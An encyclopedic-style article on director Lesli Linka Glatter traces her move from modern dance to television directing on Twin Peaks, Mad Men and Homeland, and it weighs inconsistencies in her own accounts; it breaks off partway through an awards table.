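# Lesli Linka Glatter: From Modern Dance to the Presidency of the Directors Guild of America

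## From modern dance to a first film, Tales of Meeting and Parting

Lesli Linka Glatter (born in Dallas on 26 July 1953) is an American film and television director. She first worked as a modern dancer and choreographer in the United States, Europe and Asia. She began directing with a short film, *Tales of Meeting and Parting*, which received an Academy Award nomination in 1985. She directed two feature films in the 1990s, *Now and Then* and *The Proposition*, but most of her work has been in television drama, including *Twin Peaks*, *ER*, *The West Wing*, *Mad Men* and above all the spy series *Homeland*, for which she directed 25 episodes between 2012 and 2020. She has won three awards from the Directors Guild of America and was its president from September 2021 to September 2025.

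A director in American series television usually works under a showrunner, the producer in charge of the whole series, who is most often also a writer. Episodic directors come in for single episodes, after the cast and visual style have been set. They also work fast. In Dawes's *The Good Fight* (2015), Glatter gives the example of a director who has seven days to prepare and eight to shoot. Some series also have a director-producer (or "producing director") on the permanent staff, who directs some episodes and prepares and supports the directors of the others. In the Television Academy's *Foundation Interviews* (2018), Glatter explained the job using the police series *NYPD Blue*, where Steven Bochco was the writer and showrunner and Greg Hoblit, as producing director, looked after the visual side. The Directors Guild of America (DGA, "the Guild") is the union for film and television directors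 and members of their teams, such as assistant directors and unit production managers. It bargains with the studios over pay and working conditions, provides its members with health care and a pension, and gives out the yearly DGA Awards.

The main source for Glatter's life before 1985 is interviews she gave three decades later. Other sources support a few facts, including her degree, her place in a training workshop and the Oscar nomination. The rest relies on her memory, and her accounts have not always been consistent.

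### Family and dance

Glatter's mother was a modern dancer who trained with Martha Graham and Hanya Holm, two of the founders of American modern dance, and performed on Broadway. Her father was an organiser for the women's garment union. Both came from New York, and they ended up in Texas because he was organising factories there. Glatter went to school in Texas and travelled back and forth to New York. She described her parents to Dawes as loud liberals in a very conservative state, and herself as a "red diaper baby", which is American slang for a child of communists or other radicals. Arts and politics were what the family cared about, and it expected its members to find a higher calling of some kind. (She has half-jokingly put her own union work down to her father.)

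At college she also took pre-medical courses and imagined becoming a neurosurgeon who would operate by day and give dance concerts by night, as she recalled in Emirates' profile *Lunch with Lesli Linka Glatter* (2018). She later realized that dancing would have to be full-time. She earned a Bachelor of Fine Arts in dance from Southern Methodist University in Dallas in 1974, the date given in the university's *Lesli Linka Glatter ’74 Reflects on Decades-Long Dance and Film Career*.

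After that she worked in New York, Paris, London and Tokyo. She told Emirates that she spent three years in Paris with a French theatre and dance company and another three in London, and then won a grant to teach, perform and choreograph throughout the Far East, with Tokyo as her base. This does not quite fit what she told the Television Academy, which was that she was 25 at the time of the meeting in Tokyo that changed her career. That would put the meeting in 1978 or 1979, but six years in Europe after a degree in 1974 would take her to 1980. Perhaps she began in Paris before she graduated, or perhaps one of the figures is approximate.

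She went from Tokyo to Los Angeles, a city she had never seen and was sceptical about. She taught dance and choreographed at the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts), and she performed on the local dance scene. She also took commercial work, including choreographing the music video for "The Glamorous Life", a 1984 song by the singer and percussionist Sheila E. She was a choreographer on *To Live and Die in L.A.*, William Friedkin's thriller about two Secret Service agents pursuing a counterfeiter. She remembers having a really good dance career at the time, and she later used her training to stage action scenes.

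### Yutaka Tsuji's stories

Her move away from dance began in a coffee shop in Shibuya, a busy district of Tokyo. She had two coffee shops to choose from and picked the one on the right for no particular reason. Perhaps the only free seat was at the table of Yutaka Tsuji, a Japanese man in his seventies, who waved her over. He spoke excellent English and, she says, eleven other languages. He and his wife became something like parents to her.

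Tsuji's position is a little less clear. Dawes quotes Glatter calling him "the Japanese head of cultural affairs", which sounds like a government post. In the Emirates profile, he is head of cultural affairs at the *Asahi Shimbun*, a major Japanese national newspaper, and had earlier been a Buddhist monk and a war correspondent. The newspaper job seems likelier because it is more specific and suits a former correspondent. Glatter told Dawes that he had served as a translator in the Second World War, a war he did not believe in but had no choice about joining. He could have been both a translator and a correspondent.

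Some years after they met, Tsuji told Glatter six stories about his experiences in wartime. All of them took place on Christmas Eve, although he was a Buddhist, and all were about human connection. In one telling they happened during the Second World War, in others during several wars. Glatter felt that she had to pass them on and that dance was the wrong medium. Until then, she says, it had never occurred to her to direct a film.

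In her interviews, Glatter treats it as something she simply knew that dance would not suit these stories. She told Emirates that she had always been a storyteller in dance and was only changing the medium. The film she went on to make suggests why she needed to change it. It has two spoken languages, a narrator, flashbacks and a particular war, which a choreographer would have a hard time putting on a stage without words. She was also already absorbed in cinema, and had been watching the films of Akira Kurosawa, Nagisa Oshima, Kenji Mizoguchi and Yasujiro Ozu, along with the French New Wave. According to SMU, she settled on directing after the Australian director George Miller, a friend she had met in Japan, encouraged her to tell the stories on film.

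### The Directing Workshop for Women

Another friend told her about the Directing Workshop for Women, which the American Film Institute (AFI) had founded in 1974. At that time, almost no women directed major American films, though many acted in them. Mathilde Krim, a scientist who sat on the board of the Rockefeller Foundation, offered to help the AFI change this. Jan Haag, the AFI administrator in charge, hoped for at least $200,000, but Krim could quickly secure only $30,000, so Haag and a colleague designed a very cheap programme. Participants would borrow equipment from the AFI's film school, whose students would serve as producers and cinematographers. The actors' union agreed to let its members volunteer. Twelve women were each to make two films, on a budget of $300 per film.

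The workshop was meant to help women who already worked in film become directors. Glatter did not qualify, because she did not work in film and knew hardly anyone who did. All her accounts agree on this, but they word the rule differently. She told the Television Academy that the programme was for women in the business who "hadn't directed", while the Emirates profile quotes her as saying it was for women "who have directed". The second version is probably a slip, since a workshop for new directors would have little reason to require directing experience, and the account she gave Dawes also describes women hoping to move into directing. She applied anyway, partly because applying would force her to think the idea through and write it down. The workshop took two outsiders that year, Glatter and a theatre director.

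By her account, the class had ten members and three days of training, and then each woman went off to direct with $3,000 from the programme. The AFI confirmed that she attended the workshop and made *Tales of Meeting and Parting* there when it announced her alumni medal, in a statement printed in SHOOTonline's *Lesli Linka Glatter named recipient of Franklin J. Schaffner Alumni Medal* (2016).

Three days of instruction was not much for someone who, as she put it, could not tell a key grip from a best boy. (A key grip runs the crew who rig and move the camera's supports, and a best boy is the deputy to the head of the grips or of the lighting crew.) So she volunteered on the other women's films, doing whatever was needed, while keeping her full-time job at CalArts. Dismukes's report of a talk Glatter gave in 2018, *A Special Afternoon with One of Today’s Top Directors*, mentions that she even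 did the work of a gaffer, who is in charge of the lights. Glatter usually says that she worked on ten of these films, but if the class had ten members including her, either one of the other nine made two films or one of these figures is approximate. She was among the last of the group to shoot, and by then she had watched many beginners solve, or fail to solve, problems she would soon face herself. Working on their sets was probably more useful to her than the three days of instruction.

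She also storyboarded her whole short about five times, drawing it shot by shot, because she needed practice in seeing it in her head. To learn how to talk to actors in terms they understood, she took an acting class with Joan Darling, who had directed episodes of *The Mary Tyler Moore Show* and *M\*A\*S\*H*. She tried different lenses on a still camera to find out what feeling each one gave a picture. Miller told her to watch classic films such as *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* and asked her how she would shoot particular scenes. She also shadowed him while he made his part of *Twilight Zone: The Movie*. Glatter connects all this effort to dance, where you can't fake getting your leg up in the air.

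### The film and how she paid for it

*Tales of Meeting and Parting*, which Glatter co-wrote, runs just over thirty minutes. She had no money for a longer film, so it tells only two of Tsuji's six stories. Dawes describes the setting as a Japanese prisoner-of-war camp. About three-quarters of the dialogue is in Japanese, with English subtitles, and one character is white.

People told Glatter at the time not to make the film if she ever wanted a job in Hollywood. She does not name them, but they presumably objected to the features she lists herself: a period setting, subtitles, flashbacks, narration and an almost entirely Japanese cast. The advice was sensible for someone who wanted a calling card, because a workshop film was a chance to show producers that you could do the kind of work they already paid for, and this film would not show that. Glatter says she did not care, since she was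 not looking for a job in Hollywood and only wanted to tell the stories.

The $3,000 was not enough, and Glatter told Dawes that she made up the difference by taking the choreography job on *To Live and Die in L.A.* The dates make this claim puzzling. *Films on India and Mozart head Oscar nominees list* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported the year's Oscar nominations on 8 February 1985, almost nine months before Friedkin's film opened on 1 November. The general eligibility period for those awards was 1 January to 31 December 1984, according to *1984 (57th Annual Awards) Academy Award Overview*, on a collector's website. Short films may have had a somewhat different deadline, but Glatter must have finished hers before it was nominated.

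Release dates don't show when Glatter did each job, because a feature is shot months before it opens, and the other evidence is thin. According to the Emirates profile, she applied to the workshop in her early thirties and made the short about a year later. She turned thirty in July 1983, so by that account she shot it in the second half of 1984 at the earliest, which would have left her little time to finish. But the ages given for her are unreliable, as the Tokyo dates show. The only clue for Friedkin's film is a faint one. Mikulec's essay on the thriller, *To Live and Die in L.A.*, includes a scan of two script pages, and the scan's file name contains the date 8 November 1984. If that is the date of the pages, the production was probably shooting, or preparing to shoot, around then.

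Her story is possible, but the timing is tight. A choreographer can start work before filming begins, so an early payment in the autumn of 1984 might have gone into finishing the short. Or she might have used the fee afterwards to pay off what she owed on it. She might also have confused two jobs, since "The Glamorous Life" came out in 1984 and fits the dates better. Without firm shooting dates for both films, these remain guesses, and the link to Friedkin's film rests on her recollection.

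### The nomination

*The 57th Academy Awards*, from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, confirms the nomination, listing *Tales of Meeting and Parting* among three nominees for live-action short film. The winner was *Up*, a 14-minute American film by Mike Hoover and Tim Huntley about a man who frees a hawk and then looks for it from his hang glider. The other nominee was *The Painted Door*, a 24-minute Canadian drama based on a Sinclair Ross story and set in an isolated farmhouse during a prairie winter. The category honours producers, so Glatter was nominated alongside her fellow producer, Sharon Oreck, for producing the film and not for directing it.

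When the call came, she thought it was a mistake and wanted to see the news in writing before she believed it. The ceremony took place in Los Angeles on 25 March 1985. She did not win, and she still had no plan for a career in Hollywood, but Steven Spielberg had seen the film on an aeroplane and telephoned her.

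## Learning television, from Amazing Stories and Twin Peaks to Mad Men

Glatter thought Spielberg's call was a hoax and hung up. He called back and asked her to a meeting about *Amazing Stories*, an anthology series. Most of his directors were already famous, including Martin Scorsese and Clint Eastwood, but he also wanted three newcomers. Glatter told Dawes that he picked her, Todd Holland and Phil Joanou, and gave them an episode each. She ended up directing three episodes.

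### Amazing Stories

She knew that one half-hour film was little experience, so she first asked to shadow Spielberg and one other director, who was Eastwood. She says both were brilliant but had almost nothing in common as directors, so she concluded that there was no right way to do the job and that she would have to find her own. She has often called Amazing Stories her real film school. The anthology format suited a beginner in one respect, because she had no established look to match and the production prepared each episode like a small film, as she told Emirates.

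In other respects it was a frightening place to start. Her first episode, "No Day at the Beach", was a Second World War story, and on her first day directing on a professional set she had to film 200 men storming a beach. She had nine cameras, plus three Eyemos, the small, sturdy film cameras combat cameramen had carried in that war. The night before, she dreamed that she walked onto an unfamiliar set, with a crew she did not know, and found it stacked to the ceiling with pea-green sofas.

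She told Spielberg about the sofas. He said he had a dream like that before starting anything new, and would worry if he didn't. He also gave her advice that she repeats in most of her interviews. If she sensed that a scene wasn't working, she should fix it there and then, because a director who ignores her instincts will stop having them. The problem might be the blocking (where the actors stand and move), the writing, or that she hadn't worked out what the scene was about.

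This is hard to follow in television, because stopping to rethink a scene takes time and an episodic director has very little. Glatter does most of the thinking beforehand. She works out which scenes change the course of the story and which only get people from one place to another, and divides her time accordingly. In TV Insider's *Lesli Linka Glatter on ‘Homeland’ and the ‘Landmines’ Involved in Ending It*, she calls the two kinds dollar scenes and 25-cent scenes.

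### Twin Peaks and the head on the table

Glatter next directed a television film, *Into the Homeland* (1987), and episodes of two other series, though in 2018 she told the Television Academy that she thought her next job was *Twin Peaks*. That series established her reputation among directors. Created by David Lynch and Mark Frost, it followed an FBI agent's investigation of a schoolgirl's murder in a small north-western town, with a good deal of comedy and dream imagery. Glatter was deeply impressed by the pilot when she saw it at a screening with a friend, and she eventually got a call.

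She directed four episodes of *Twin Peaks*: Episode 5 in the first season, and Episodes 10, 13 and 23 in the second. (The German broadcaster's titles, which many viewers now use, are "Cooper's Dreams", "The Man Behind Glass", "Demons" and "The Condemned Woman".) She also appeared briefly on screen. One of the four episodes brought her first DGA Award nomination, but records differ on which. *The Craft of the Director*, the DGA's account of an evening with her, gives "Episode 32006", while other lists of her awards give Episode 5. The DGA's number looks like a production code. If its last digits stand for the sixth episode of season two, it refers to Episode 13, which she did direct. That reading is a guess, but the number doesn't fit easily with Episode 5, which belongs to season one.

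The *Twin Peaks* story Glatter tells most often is about a scene Lynch directed. The FBI agent and the local sheriff talk across a table in a bank's safe-deposit room. The lens is wide and the camera never moves. A large stuffed animal head lies on the table between them, and in her telling nobody mentions it. Glatter thought this was genius and asked Lynch how he had come up with it. He looked at her strangely and said, "It was there." The set dresser had been about to hang the head on the wall when Lynch walked in, saw it on the table and told him to leave it.

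Glatter calls the animal a moose in her quoted remarks to Dawes, to the Television Academy and at the Guild's evening. A 2017 Los Angeles Times profile describes it as a deer and places the scene in the pilot. The newspaper is right about the animal, since the head on screen is a deer's. The moose presumably got into the story in the retelling. The difference doesn't affect the point of the anecdote, but it is a reminder that the details of her stories from thirty years back have shifted even though the gist has stayed the same.

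Glatter learned from Lynch that a director should plan everything and still notice what is in front of her. The lesson struck her so hard because of her background.

Glatter told the Guild's audience that a choreographer needs to know she has thought the whole thing through, and she had prepared her first film in the same way. Spielberg's example had reinforced that habit, but after seeing Lynch's she felt free to depart from the drawings.

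### Other people's styles

A director can choose the look of an anthology episode, but not of an episode of most other series. Over the next two decades, Glatter mainly worked in styles that others had established.

She joined *NYPD Blue* in its first season, when the show was still developing. Greg Hoblit, the producing director, wanted the camera to move where another series would cut. It might whip from a face to something else and back, as an eye does. He favoured long lenses, which narrow the view and are used from a distance, and he did without the Steadicam, a harness that smooths out an operator's steps. Each movement had to feel real and have a reason. The camerawork was nervous and fluid, nearly the opposite of Lynch's fixed wide shot in the bank, and Glatter had to be able to work in both styles.

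She established the style herself when she directed the pilot of *Gilmore Girls*, a comedy-drama about a single mother and her teenage daughter. A pilot's director helps settle the casting, pace and look that later directors inherit. The main problem here was the fast, allusive dialogue written by the creator, Amy Sherman-Palladino. The two leads had to sound as if they had read the books they mentioned, and several actresses ruled themselves out by stumbling over Jack Kerouac's name at their auditions. Alexis Bledel, who had acted only in two school plays, got the part of the daughter. As the cast got quicker at the dialogue, the scripts grew to almost 80 pages.

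On *The West Wing*, set among a president's staff, Glatter studied the job of producing director. Thomas Schlamme, her predecessor as Guild president, held that job, working alongside the writer Aaron Sorkin. He made sure visiting directors had what they needed, and then wanted them to make their own film. This mattered because the script was not always ready on the first day. Glatter compared Sorkin's years to Italy, with unreliable trains and the best pasta ever, and the period under his successor, John Wells, to Switzerland. She liked Wells too. She spent years based at his company, working on *ER* as well as *The West Wing*, and found that he gave directors freedom and expected their best work in return.

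### Two features and a failed pilot

Her first feature, *Now and Then* (1995), is about four women, played by Demi Moore, Melanie Griffith, Rosie O'Donnell and Rita Wilson, who look back on the summer when they were twelve. Reviews were mostly poor, but the film earned more than $25 million in North American cinemas. Glatter says that decades later, women in their twenties still told her what it had meant to them, because few coming-of-age films took a girl's point of view.

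That success got her a second film, *The Proposition* (1998), a 1930s drama with Madeleine Stowe and Kenneth Branagh. It got poor reviews and took well under $1 million. She told Dawes that PolyGram, the company behind it, was going bankrupt and dumped a whole slate of films. PolyGram was not quite bankrupt, but Seagram, a Canadian drinks and entertainment group, agreed to buy it two months after the film opened, and its film division did not survive the deal. PolyGram may well have skimped on the release because its future was uncertain, though that would not explain the reviews. Glatter told Emirates that she had also looked at the creative side and asked what she could have done better.

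She gives another reason why one failure ended her run in features. A man who directs a successful film may get to direct five more, she says, whereas a woman whose next film fails has to go away and reinvent herself. Her own career fits that pattern, but it's impossible to tell how much was due to her sex and how much to a film that hardly anyone saw. She had directed episodes of *ER* and *Murder One* between the two features, so her return to television was less abrupt than it sounds. She told the Los Angeles Times that she had never considered television the lesser medium.

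Glatter once directed a pilot that the network did not pick up, "for various reasons", and she took the blame. By her account, the network then blacklisted her. She names neither the pilot nor the network, so only her word supports the story. She also turned down the best-paid film anyone had offered her, because she found it nasty and wondered whether people would remember her for it if a bus hit her while she was making it.

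### The lawnmower

By 2009 Glatter had directed four episodes of *Mad Men*, Matthew Weiner's slow, carefully styled drama about a New York advertising agency in the 1960s. The script for her fifth, "Guy Walks Into an Advertising Agency", by Weiner and Robin Veith, alarmed her. The agency's British owners arrive with Guy MacKendrick, a charming young executive who is to run the office. At a party for the visitors, a drunken secretary drives a John Deere lawnmower over his foot, spraying her colleagues with blood. Glatter thought it would be either "absolutely ludicrous" or incredible.

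Some of the cast had the same worry. In Uproxx's oral history of the scene, Rich Sommer, who played one of the men in it, remembered wondering whether the series had done something it could never recover from. Weiner wondered how, with the characters drunk at party after party, nothing like this had happened before.

Glatter storyboarded the accident as an action sequence set in an office. She had one day to shoot it and one try at each of the big effects, including the mower hitting the wall and the glass breaking, so the crew ran tests beforehand to decide how gory to make it. The actors remembered all the main points as she did. Jamie Thomas King, who played MacKendrick, recalled the storyboards, the many rehearsals and the single day for the stunts. Sommer said that the blast of blood in the finished episode was the only one they filmed.

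The production had found a real 1960s mower, and Crista Flanagan, who played the secretary, had practised driving it around cones in the car park. But its exhaust kept setting off an alarm indoors, so crew members tied a rope to the front and pulled it with the engine off while Flanagan pretended to drive.

The blood spray was the most rehearsed shot of the day. Four actors had to look astonished by something they knew was coming, and they had only one take. According to Weiner, Glatter told them the spray would come on the count of three and arranged with the effects coordinator to fire it on two. The spray was fake blood mixed with scraps of cloth, which stood in for sock and shoe. Michael Gladis, another of the four, says he had not planned the odd flailing gesture he makes.

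The scene also has to change tone very fast. The party doubles as a farewell for Joan, the office manager, who is leaving to be a surgeon's wife and has just learned that her husband will never be a surgeon in New York. Peggy, a copywriter who knows none of this, tells Joan how glad she is for her while the mower is already going around behind them. The A.V. Club's *Mad Men* review pointed out that putting the accident in the background of this conversation makes it stranger and weightier. The viewer is absorbed in Joan's disappointment and isn't prepared for a joke. Joan is then the one who stays calm and ties the tourniquet.

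The comedy gets darker afterwards. When Roger Sterling, one of the agency's partners, hears that MacKendrick might lose his foot, he jokes that the man had only just got it in the door. Cultural Learnings' *Mad Men* (2009), a blog review, describes a man squeegeeing blood off a window behind the laughing staff. Glatter kept the injury in view while inviting the audience to laugh at it, though King remembers that a mangled prosthetic foot proved too gory for the final cut.

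Weiner thought most of the difficulty was in the writing. He told Empire, in *Showrunner Matthew Weiner Reveals 7 Mad Men Secrets*, that the story was very hard to get right but the scene was easier to execute, because Glatter and the effects crew did this sort of thing all the time, "just not on Mad Men". Glatter remembers the day as very challenging, and the two accounts can both be true. After the beach landing and years of *ER*, she knew how to stage mayhem under time pressure, but making it fit this series was unfamiliar.

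Most reviewers thought it did. James Poniewozik, in Time's *Mad Men Watch*, joked that the episode was bloody enough to make up for several weeks of smoking and brooding, though he found a reference to Vietnam clumsy. The reviewer in Slate's *Week 6* (2009) sat bolt upright and spilled his whisky. He admired how the episode had made the corporate reshuffle seem like its big surprise, but complained that Roger and Betty, Don Draper's wife, were becoming one-dimensional. The A.V. Club gave the episode an A-minus and noted that the accident mostly put the office back where it had started.

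These reviews cover the writing much more than the directing, as reviews of series television tend to. Maureen Ryan of the Chicago Tribune was an exception, singling out Glatter's staging of the party and the injury. The DGA Award for dramatic series, which Glatter won for the episode in early 2010, is better evidence of her contribution because it comes from other directors. The episode also brought her first Emmy nomination.

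*Mad Men and Mad Women from Twin Peaks* suggested that the mower accident could be an in-joke about *The Straight Story*, Lynch's 1999 film about an old man who crosses Iowa on a riding mower. That seems unlikely, since the mower was in the script before it reached Glatter, and Weiner traces the idea to all that drinking. In 2020 Glatter taught the episode in a master class for Sundance Co//ab, the Sundance Institute's online school, and gave the students her shot list.

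## Homeland and the work of a director-producer

*Homeland* ran for eight seasons on the American cable channel Showtime, from 2011 to 2020. Howard Gordon and Alex Gansa based it on an Israeli series called *Prisoners of War*, and Gansa was the showrunner. The main character is Carrie Mathison (Claire Danes), a brilliant CIA officer with bipolar disorder, and Saul Berenson (Mandy Patinkin) is her mentor. In the first season, Carrie suspects that Nicholas Brody (Damian Lewis), a Marine who has come home after eight years as a prisoner of al-Qaeda, now works for his captors.

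The producers first approached Glatter for that season, but she was busy as an executive producer and director on another series. She watched *Homeland*, changing her mind about Brody from week to week, and agreed to be a guest director when they asked again for season two. Michael Cuesta, who had directed the pilot and served as director-producer for two seasons, then left to make a film, and the producers offered her a permanent place. From season three she was a director and executive producer.

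The Los Angeles Times reported in 2017 that Glatter directed four episodes a season. One guest episode plus four in each of six seasons would add up to her total of 25, though the actual number may have varied by season.

### Forty pages in one room

Her guest episode was "Q&A", in which Carrie has to get Brody, who is in custody, to reveal a planned attack on the United States. Henry Bromell, whose parents had both worked for the CIA, wrote the script, and 40 pages of it took place in a single interrogation room. Glatter panicked when she read it. The lawnmower episode of *Mad Men* had worried her because so much happened in it, but this script had two people talking, which, as she told Dawes, left her with nothing to hide behind.

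She watched other interrogations, including the one in the film *Marathon Man* and an episode of the police series *Homicide: Life on the Street* that consists entirely of one, and became convinced that two people in a room could hold an audience. Cuesta then told her not to be scared to be simple, and to trust the material. This was useful advice for a guest director, who might otherwise have tried to impress with clever camera moves.

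Keeping it simple still took preparation. Brody had spent eight years learning to withstand questions, so Carrie could not break him just by pressing harder. Glatter went through the scene with Danes and Lewis to find its turning points, where Carrie sees an opening, and to work out what she could say to make him take it. In the interview *Lesli Linka Glatter (‘Homeland’) on the support system of female directors*, Glatter tells Springer that they discussed and rehearsed all this beforehand.

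Glatter put a camera on each actor and had them play the whole scene through, as if on stage. Directors often film one side of a conversation and then the other, so a line and the reaction to it may come from different performances. With two cameras, she filmed the line and the reaction together. She normally likes to stand close to the camera and the actor, but she couldn't choose between the two actors.

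Glatter shot three takes of the scene. She says the first was amazing, but a couple of the turns had not happened yet. In the second, when Carrie asks whether there is a plot against America, Lewis waited a very long time before saying yes. Glatter doesn't think that pause was in the first take. She felt that in the second the events of the scene were passing right through the actors' bodies, and she used that take. She doesn't indicate whether she asked for the pause or Lewis came up with it himself.

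Friedlander writes in *Homeland's World View* that the scene was filmed "in one long take". Each take was continuous, but there were three takes, and the editor could cut between two cameras.

At a 2018 event with Danes, which Backstage covered in *‘Homeland’ Director Lesli Linka Glatter + Claire Danes Talk Collaborating* (2018), Glatter advised directors to give an actor a verb, because telling someone to be sadder only produces an outward show of sadness. The Los Angeles Times reporter had watched her do this with the child who played Carrie's daughter, in a scene where the girl offers cookies to Peter Quinn, a former CIA operative recovering from a stroke. Glatter knelt to the girl's height and told her to make him work for the cookie.

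### One night for a hanging

In the season three finale, "The Star", the Iranian authorities hang Brody from a construction crane while Carrie watches from an angry crowd. Glatter had one ten-hour night to film the scene, so she listed the essential shots and, separately, those she would like if there was time. She held every discussion in advance and kept the storyboards up on the set so that nobody would spend the night asking what came next.

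With the two lists, she sorts single shots the way she sorts dollar scenes from 25-cent scenes. The lists also protect the story if the night's shoot goes badly, because any shots she has to drop will come off the wish list.

In "The Drone Queen", which opened season four, a mob in Pakistan drags an American agent, played by Corey Stoll, out of a car and beats him to death. The production filmed in Cape Town in winter, when the light was usable only from 8:30 to 4:30, so Glatter spread the sequence over three days and filmed the material around the attack first. Stoll wanted to do the stunt himself, and he is the one the mob pulls through the car window. The actors rehearsed it several times before going out on the street.

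### The drone scene

Glatter won her second DGA Award for "From A to B and Back Again", an episode from later that season. In 2026, about twelve years after filming it, she went through its central scene shot by shot for Feld's *Shot to Remember*, a feature in the Guild's magazine. Carrie, who now runs the CIA station in Islamabad, has already tried to kill the terrorist leader Haissam Haqqani with a drone strike, but killed a wedding party instead. In this scene, her drone follows Haqqani's nephew Aayan, a medical student she has recruited, to a meeting in the mountains. Haqqani steps out of his vehicle holding Saul captive, kisses Aayan and then shoots him. Carrie orders a strike despite Saul's presence.

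Glatter wanted the audience to see the event from the operations room, the drone, and the ground beside Haqqani and Aayan, all at once. To help separate the large view from the private one, she would take in a whole location with a very wide lens, 21 or even 14 millimetres, and then jump to a 200-millimetre lens. A long lens shows only a small part of the scene and makes people at different distances look pressed together, so Carrie, Quinn and the drone operator seem to crowd one another as they argue over the order. The operations room is a cool blue because people running an operation are supposed to be objective, while the mountains are warm.

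The actors in that room could not see any of this, because the helicopter footage for the drone's view was scheduled to be filmed after their scenes. Danes played her horror to an X on a green screen while an assistant director described what was happening and slammed two pieces of wood together for the gunshot. Glatter began the day with wide angles and then moved to close-ups. She had to film in every direction but did not want to go round the room twice, so she finished each direction before turning the cameras. The difficulty was keeping the actors from using up their best work too early.

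Glatter had a single day at the remote mountain location to film the ground scenes, the aerial shots and Aayan's journey there. She left the helicopter shots until last because the drone's view could not include a film crew. Some of the crew ran out of view with the equipment, and the rest hid in a truck or in the brush. Glatter went up in the helicopter to direct the zooms. The wind between the mountains was strong, her monitor kept cutting out, and she could hardly communicate with the ground. The actors already knew the scene, so they could carry on without her. They got through it one and a half times before the helicopter had to come down for safety.

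Glatter was in Cape Town and her editor, Michael Ruscio, was in the United States, so they worked through the night over a connection with a five-second delay. She remembers a twelve-hour time difference, though even Los Angeles is only nine or ten hours behind Cape Town. Their main problem was deciding where the audience should be at each moment, for example on the ground when Saul appears or with Carrie as she sees him.

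Glatter says she could have played the whole scene on Danes's face and the story would have been clear. She cut away because she thought the scene would be weaker if the audience did not feel Haqqani as a human being. This seems right, because if the audience saw him only through the drone's camera, he would be a figure on a screen, as he is to Carrie, and they would share her view with no reason to doubt it. For Aayan's death, Glatter put the camera low, at his level, so that nobody looks down on him.

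Glatter thinks Carrie would probably have killed Saul if Quinn hadn't physically stopped her, but she isn't sure. Glatter was just as undecided about a later moment when Carrie sweeps everything off her desk. She and Danes tried it bigger and smaller, and filmed a version with tears that they didn't use.

### Is it choreography?

Glatter has said that designing an action sequence is very much like choreographing a dance. Danes made the same connection in the Los Angeles Times, saying that Glatter "really understands time and space" and knows how to put people and objects in motion.

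There are reasons to be careful about crediting this to Glatter's dance training. Everyone who works with her knows that she used to dance, and it is an attractive explanation for anything she does well. Plenty of directors with no dance training storyboard their action and rehearse their stunts, and *Homeland* used a restless handheld camera before she arrived. She also calls the interrogation in "Q&A" a dance, but if the word covers two people talking in a room, it no longer describes much that is distinctive about her work. She limits the comparison herself, telling TV Insider that action doesn't interest her much unless it comes from character.

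Assistant directors run the set for one director after another, so they can compare how directors work. Sunday Stevens, the first assistant director, told Friedlander that Glatter, as a former choreographer, needs to see everything "like a stage piece from top to bottom". Wendy Bledsoe, another assistant director, described Seith Mann, a regular visiting director, as more like a jazz player who makes things up in the moment. Glatter habitually ran scenes whole, as she did in "Q&A" and again in the mountains, where the actors could keep going while her monitor failed. Dance may well have given her that habit, and there is better evidence for this than for the broader claim that her scenes look like dances.

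### Preparing the ground for other directors

Other directors made most episodes of *Homeland*, and looking after them was the other half of Glatter's job. According to Friedlander, she usually directed the first two episodes of a season, one in the middle and the finale. The early ones mattered most to her colleagues because the series changed location so often. After three seasons based in Charlotte, North Carolina, the production went to Cape Town, Berlin, New York and Morocco, among other places, and each time she had to work out again how the show should look.

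Before visiting directors arrived, she scouted locations so they would have good ones to choose from. She gave each of them a book with scripts, DVDs, photographs of the cast and diagrams of the sets. She also told them how particular actors liked to work and what problems to expect. She required the team to revisit every location the day before filming, even at a weekend, in case something had changed.

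Then she let the directors work. She was around during preparation and available whenever they needed her, but she would not stand behind a director at the monitor and ask for the camera to move three feet, which she told Dawes would be insulting. Directors could also depart from the handheld style and use a dolly, a wheeled platform that moves the camera smoothly, if they had a good reason. She had learned much of this approach from Thomas Schlamme on *The West Wing*.

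Glatter could hold back during filming because of the work she had done earlier. A visiting director who has never seen the sets or met the actors needs so much help on the day that it is hard to provide it without taking over. Dan Attias, who directed an elaborate embassy attack in season four, said directors could "hit the ground running" because the team had thought through the technical problems in advance. Mann liked being free to find his own interpretation. Both were regulars speaking to their own union's magazine while the show was still in production, so they were unlikely to complain, but their praise matches what Glatter says she was trying to do.

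The job also involved her in larger decisions about the show. Each year the writers, producers and leads spent time in Washington asking intelligence officials and journalists what worried them most, and based the season on the answers. In Berlin, the team was about to film a terrorist attack in the underground when attackers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. Glatter said in Awards Daily's *Emmy Nominee Lesli Linka Glatter On Directing ‘Homeland’* that she and her colleagues gathered the crew that morning and made changes, which she did not specify.

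People on the set of the last season, in Morocco, spoke about ten languages. Glatter compared it to the children's game of telephone, saying that you ask for a trash can and, several translations later, someone hands you a banana with a big smile.

### The finale

Glatter had never directed a series finale before "Prisoners of War", and she saw many ways it could go wrong. In the episode, the American president has died in a helicopter crash in Afghanistan and war is close. To prevent it, Carrie needs the helicopter's flight recorder, but the Russians will hand it over only if she names Saul's most valuable agent in Moscow, and Saul won't tell her who it is. Glatter has often said that her favourite *Homeland* scenes are those in which two people hold opposite views and both are right, as Carrie and Saul do at the end of the series.

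Gansa kept rewriting the last twenty pages until a few days before Glatter had to film them. By then the production had left Morocco because of logistical problems, and the crew had to build an Afghan military outpost in Santa Clarita, California, as she recalled in TheWrap's *How ‘Homeland’ Director Lesli Linka Glatter Navigated the ‘Landmines’ of the Series*.

TV Guide noted that the episode has no firefights or bombings and gets its tension from procedure. The agent dies off screen. Glatter explained in Awards Daily's *Lesli Linka Glatter Directs the Emotional Pyrotechnics of the Homeland Series Finale* (2020) that she cuts to Saul at that moment because he had promised to protect the agent and failed.

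In the closing minutes, Carrie is living in Moscow as an apparent traitor and has published a book denouncing the CIA. Saul finds a message from her hidden in a copy and realizes that she has taken his dead agent's place. Gansa thought of this the day before filming, so the production designer, John Kretschmer, had to make the book overnight. Patinkin and Danes were in different places for the sequence, which depends on the look on Patinkin's face as Saul understands.

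### Counting the awards

Glatter won her third DGA Award for the finale. Published totals of her nominations vary, so the table lists each piece of her directing recognised by the Guild or by the Television Academy, which gives the Emmys. *Zero Day* is a Netflix series from 2025.

| Work | First shown | DGA Award | Emmy for directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin Peaks*, "Episode 32006" | 1990 | Nominated | – |
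| *Mad Men*, "Guy Walks Into an Advertising Agency" | 2009 | Won | Nominated |
| *Homeland*, "Q&A" | 2012 | Nominated | Nominated |
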